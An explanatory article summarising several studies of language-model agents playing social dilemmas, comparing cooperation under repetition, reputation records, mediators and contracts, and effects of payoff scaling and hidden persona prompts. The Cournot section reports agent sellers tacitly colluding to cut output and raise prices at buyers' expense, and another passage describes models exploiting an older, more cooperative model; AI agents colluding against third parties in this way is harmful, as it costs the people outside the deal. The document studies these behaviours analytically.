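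A **contract** attaches a payment to each action and takes effect only if every player signs. Suppose a defector in the prisoner's dilemma must pay its partner 2. If the partner cooperates, a player now gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting. If the partner defects, the player gets 0 + 2 = 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, because the two payments cancel out. Cooperating is better either way, and neither player pays when both cooperate.

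Each agent designs and proposes a mediator or contract, and then all the agents vote for every proposal they approve of. The proposal with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. Each agent then decides whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract. Software carries out the winning plan automatically, so no agent can break a contract it has signed.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, full records, mediators and contracts can each support full cooperation in equilibrium. Where the game repeats, this requires a high enough chance of another round. For basic records, they prove a weaker version in which the threat of punishment need not be credible. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all of these mechanisms.

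### Which mechanisms worked

The table shows each model's average payoff over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| | One round, no mechanism | Repetition | Basic records | Full records | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
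| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| **Average** | **0.07** | **0.59** | **0.32** | **0.23** | **0.70** | **0.80** |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most games, and the other models exploited it.

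The averages also hide large differences between games:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Basic records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Full records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, these numbers are also cooperation rates, with later rounds counting for less under repetition and reputation. In the trust game, they measure only how often player 1 invested, because the two players' payoffs add up to 20 if player 1 invests and 8 if it doesn't. The total is the same whether or not player 2 shares, so a score of 0.89 is compatible with any division of the returns.

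In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition was much less effective with three players than with two. In a group, one defector lowers everyone's payoff, and the others can punish it only by withholding contributions from each other as well. A contract avoids this problem because only the defector pays.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned most. The average payoff fell to 0.02 with no mechanism, but rose to 0.99 with repetition and to almost 1 with mediators and contracts. Most of the missing cooperation in the first table therefore came from the weaker models in the mix. But the simulation changes only how common each model is, so no model can learn a new way to cheat. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run the simulation for reputation, because an agent's payoff there depends on the whole group it moves through.

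### Why the records helped so little

Agents with more information about their partners cooperated less. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra history, or their wording of it, may have confused the models. Each line of a full record can include the earlier matches of the agent it names, so the text quickly becomes a tree of nested matches.

The models used the records to punish but not to reward. They defected in 80 to 100 per cent of cases against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Part of this difference may come from timing, since agents without a record exist only in the first round, before anyone has seen a defection. In the reputation games, the models cited uncertainty about what the others would do in 58 per cent of cases and never gave reciprocity as a reason.

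As a check, Tewolde and colleagues used a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best choice as long as the partner cooperates too. With basic records, the agents averaged 4.96 points out of 5, compared with 3.67 in a single round without a mechanism and 4.33 with contracts. This suggests that they could read the records well enough to coordinate when they had nothing to gain by cheating. In the dilemmas, they also had to predict that a good record would benefit them later, something the learning agents of 2021 failed to learn to do.

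Small changes in the set-up had large effects. In the prisoner's dilemma with full records, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.89 points when shown two past rounds and 1.09 when shown three. With basic records, the models cooperated less as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 per cent, the opposite of what theory predicts. Repetition gave similar results at all of these settings.

### Contracts that leave one side worse off

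In most games, at least one proposed mediator or contract won everyone's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the point, whatever the others did. Writing contracts that supported cooperation was harder in the trust game, because the two players have different roles but a contract attaches the same payment to an action whoever takes it. Claude's contracts did so 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 67 per cent for the other models.

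Mediators did worse than contracts on average because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, even to a well-designed mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

Contracts produced the highest total payoff but also some very unequal shares. In the public goods game, Qwen averaged 1.78 points, while Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. Claude's result varied widely between repetitions, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. In their simulation, the problem mostly disappeared once the models that occasionally defected had become rare.

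A contract can create such gaps because its payments can be much larger than the gains from cooperation. If a contract in the prisoner's dilemma pays a cooperator 5 at its partner's expense, a cooperator who meets a defector gets 5 and the defector gets −2. This is also how the Gemini agents could average more than 1 on a scale where 1 means full cooperation. A player that signs a contract and then misplays it can cause this even if no player has hidden its payoffs.

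### Private valuations in a network and a market

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) give each agent a private valuation, so agents don't know each other's payoffs. In the basic set-up, an agent also doesn't know how many others it faces and sees only the combined total of everyone's moves. With two players, that total reveals the other's move. The reported games use Google's Gemini Pro.

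In the network game, agents bid for capacity. Each pays its bid and receives a share of the capacity equal to its share of the total bids. Suppose two agents each value the whole capacity at 2. In the one-round equilibrium both bid 0.5, so each gets half the capacity, worth 1, and keeps a payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the capacity but keeps 0.9. Cooperation lowers the price without changing how the capacity is divided, and the agents gain at the expense of the network's owner, who collects 0.2 instead of 1.

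Whether the agents reached such an outcome depended on the prompt:

- Agents told to maximise their payoff for the current round settled at the one-round equilibrium.
- Agents told to maximise their total over all rounds, without further advice, changed their moves slowly, and the outcome depended on how they happened to start.
- Agents that weren't told the number of rounds wavered between short-term and long-term play.
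- Agents that also received strategic advice cooperated, and came close to the highest combined payoff after several ten-round trials.

The prompt included an explanation that lower bids on both sides would save everyone money, and instructions to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish exploitation. The experiment therefore shows that the agents can carry out a cooperative plan, but not that they would have chosen one on their own.

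Yao and colleagues found that fairness was central to the agents' reasoning. In one trial, an agent bid 0.1 and its partner bid 0.2. The agent got a third of the capacity and a payoff of 0.57, while a partner with the same valuation would have got 1.13. The agent kept its bid at 0.1, reasoning that it was still doing better than the 0.5 it had started with and that its low bid invited the partner to match it and "equalize our profits".

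A partner could exploit this patience. If the agent kept using 0.5 as its test, the partner could bid 0.23 in every round without provoking it. The partner would get about 1.17 and leave the agent with 0.5. No bid could earn more than about 1.21 against a bid of 0.1, so the partner would get nearly the full reward for cheating while the agent waited for it to become fair. Yao and colleagues didn't test a partner of this kind.

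Tewolde and colleagues found almost no concern about unequal payoffs in their models' reasoning, which was mostly about the models' own payoffs and the equilibrium of the game. Yao and colleagues told their agents that everyone could gain together, which may explain why the reasoning differed between the two studies. Both studies took the reasons from what the models wrote, and those reasons may not be what produced the models' moves.

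### What happens when the partner cheats

Yao and colleagues tested a cheating partner in their second game, a Cournot market. Its payoffs are those of two sellers who have no costs and each choose a quantity, with the price equal to 15 minus the total quantity. The table adds the buyers' surplus, which is what the goods are worth to buyers minus what they pay. In the last two rows, the experimenters chose the second seller's quantity.

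| Stage | Quantities | Price | Sellers' payoffs | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 5 and 5 | 5 | 25 and 25 | 50 |
| Round 2: the first seller holds back | 4 and 5 | 6 | 24 and 30 | 40.5 |
| Round 5: both cooperate | 3.75 and 3.75 | 7.5 | 28.1 and 28.1 | 28.1 |
| The second seller cheats, the first retaliates | 5 and 5.625 | 4.375 | 21.9 and 24.6 | 56.4 |
| The second seller makes amends | 3.75 and 2.5 | 8.75 | 32.8 and 21.9 | 19.5 |

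The first seller took a small loss in round 2 to signal restraint, and by round 5 the two had equal shares. As a result, the sellers gained about 6 between them, while the buyers lost about 22. Yao and colleagues call the result socially optimal, but they count only the agents' payoffs. For the buyers, it is the same kind of collusion as when firms secretly share a market.

When the second seller cheated, the first stopped cooperating at once and produced 5. The cheat then earned 24.6, less than the 28.1 it would have earned from continued cooperation. Punishing it left the first seller only about 0.1 below what its own best reply would have earned. The first seller resumed cooperating as soon as its partner cut production. The fairness the agents expressed was therefore conditional, much like tit-for-tat, lapsing when a partner openly exploited it and returning when the partner made up for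 the damage.

Cooperation also lapsed near the end. In a ten-round game, one seller raised its quantity to 4.5 in round 9. In the last round, the other produced 5.25, exactly the most profitable reply to 4.5. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) also found that older models drifted towards defection as an announced final round approached, in games where all payoffs were public.

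Yao and colleagues describe this behaviour with a formula in which an agent cares about its own payoff and gives some weight to its partner's payoff and to keeping their quantities equal. They infer these two weights from the agent's moves, but a single move can't determine both. When the first seller retaliated by producing 5, they assumed that it no longer cared about its partner's payoff and concluded that it cared strongly about equal quantities. But each seller also produces 5 in the one-round equilibrium, so a seller with no interest in equality could have made the same move.

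Hidden valuations made fairness harder to judge. The agents tended to assume that others shared their valuation, and they treated equal quantities as fair. With valuations of 15 and 12, however, equal quantities of 3.75 give payoffs of 28.1 and 16.9. The agents still behaved as if they were alike when the gap between valuations was small, but abruptly switched to playing their own best responses when it was large.

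Cooperation also broke down among more than two agents when they could see only the total. Yao and colleagues consider this irrational, because an agent needs only the total to calculate its own payoff. But the total, like the slowdown of a shared server, doesn't reveal who cheated. The agents could still have punished the whole group whenever the total rose, though this would also have hurt those who had kept to the deal.

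### Payoff units, language and hidden instructions

In theory, multiplying every payoff in a game by ten doesn't change how it should be played, including how patient players must be to cooperate. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether language models behave this way. Five models each played copies of themselves in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, for a total of 10,000 games. The penalties were multiplied by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, and the prompts were in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic.

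The penalties were public, but each agent's prompt also included a line that its partner never saw, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The persona effect in the table is the cooperation rate of agents told they were cooperative minus that of agents told they were selfish, in percentage points. The small penalties are those multiplied by 0.01 or 0.1, so none exceeds 1.

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across scales | Persona effect, small penalties | Persona effect, larger penalties |
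|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% and 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% and 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% and 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% and 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% and 91% | −44 | −30 |

Every model's cooperation rate changed with the scale, but not in the same direction. Grok mostly defected when the numbers were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were large, while Qwen cooperated slightly less as they grew. The average rate across all five models moved by only 15 points, even though Grok's moved by 64.

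The private instructions often had the opposite of their expected effect. With small penalties, all five models cooperated more when their prompt called them selfish. Qwen's difference of 91 points means that its "selfish" agents cooperated at least 91 per cent of the time and its "cooperative" ones at most 9 per cent. A partner that inferred a cooperative instruction from cooperation would nearly always have been wrong. Han and colleagues don't know the reason. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation, where "cooperative" might suggest helping the police, but that wouldn't explain why the effect reverses for Claude and Gemini when the penalties grow.

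The agents also responded less to their partners than a punishment strategy requires. An agent's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's. Most games didn't match tit-for-tat or any of the other three standard strategies that Han and colleagues looked for, and nearly all the games that a classifier labelled as tit-for-tat resembled it only loosely.

Within each model, sensitivity to the scale differed by a factor of about two between languages, and it was greatest in English for four of the five models. Some of this difference may be due to the templates rather than the languages, because the Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties but asked the agent to maximise a reward.

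These results limit how far a single cooperation rate can be trusted to describe a model. An agent tested on prices in dollars may play differently when deployed on prices in cents, even though the game is the same.
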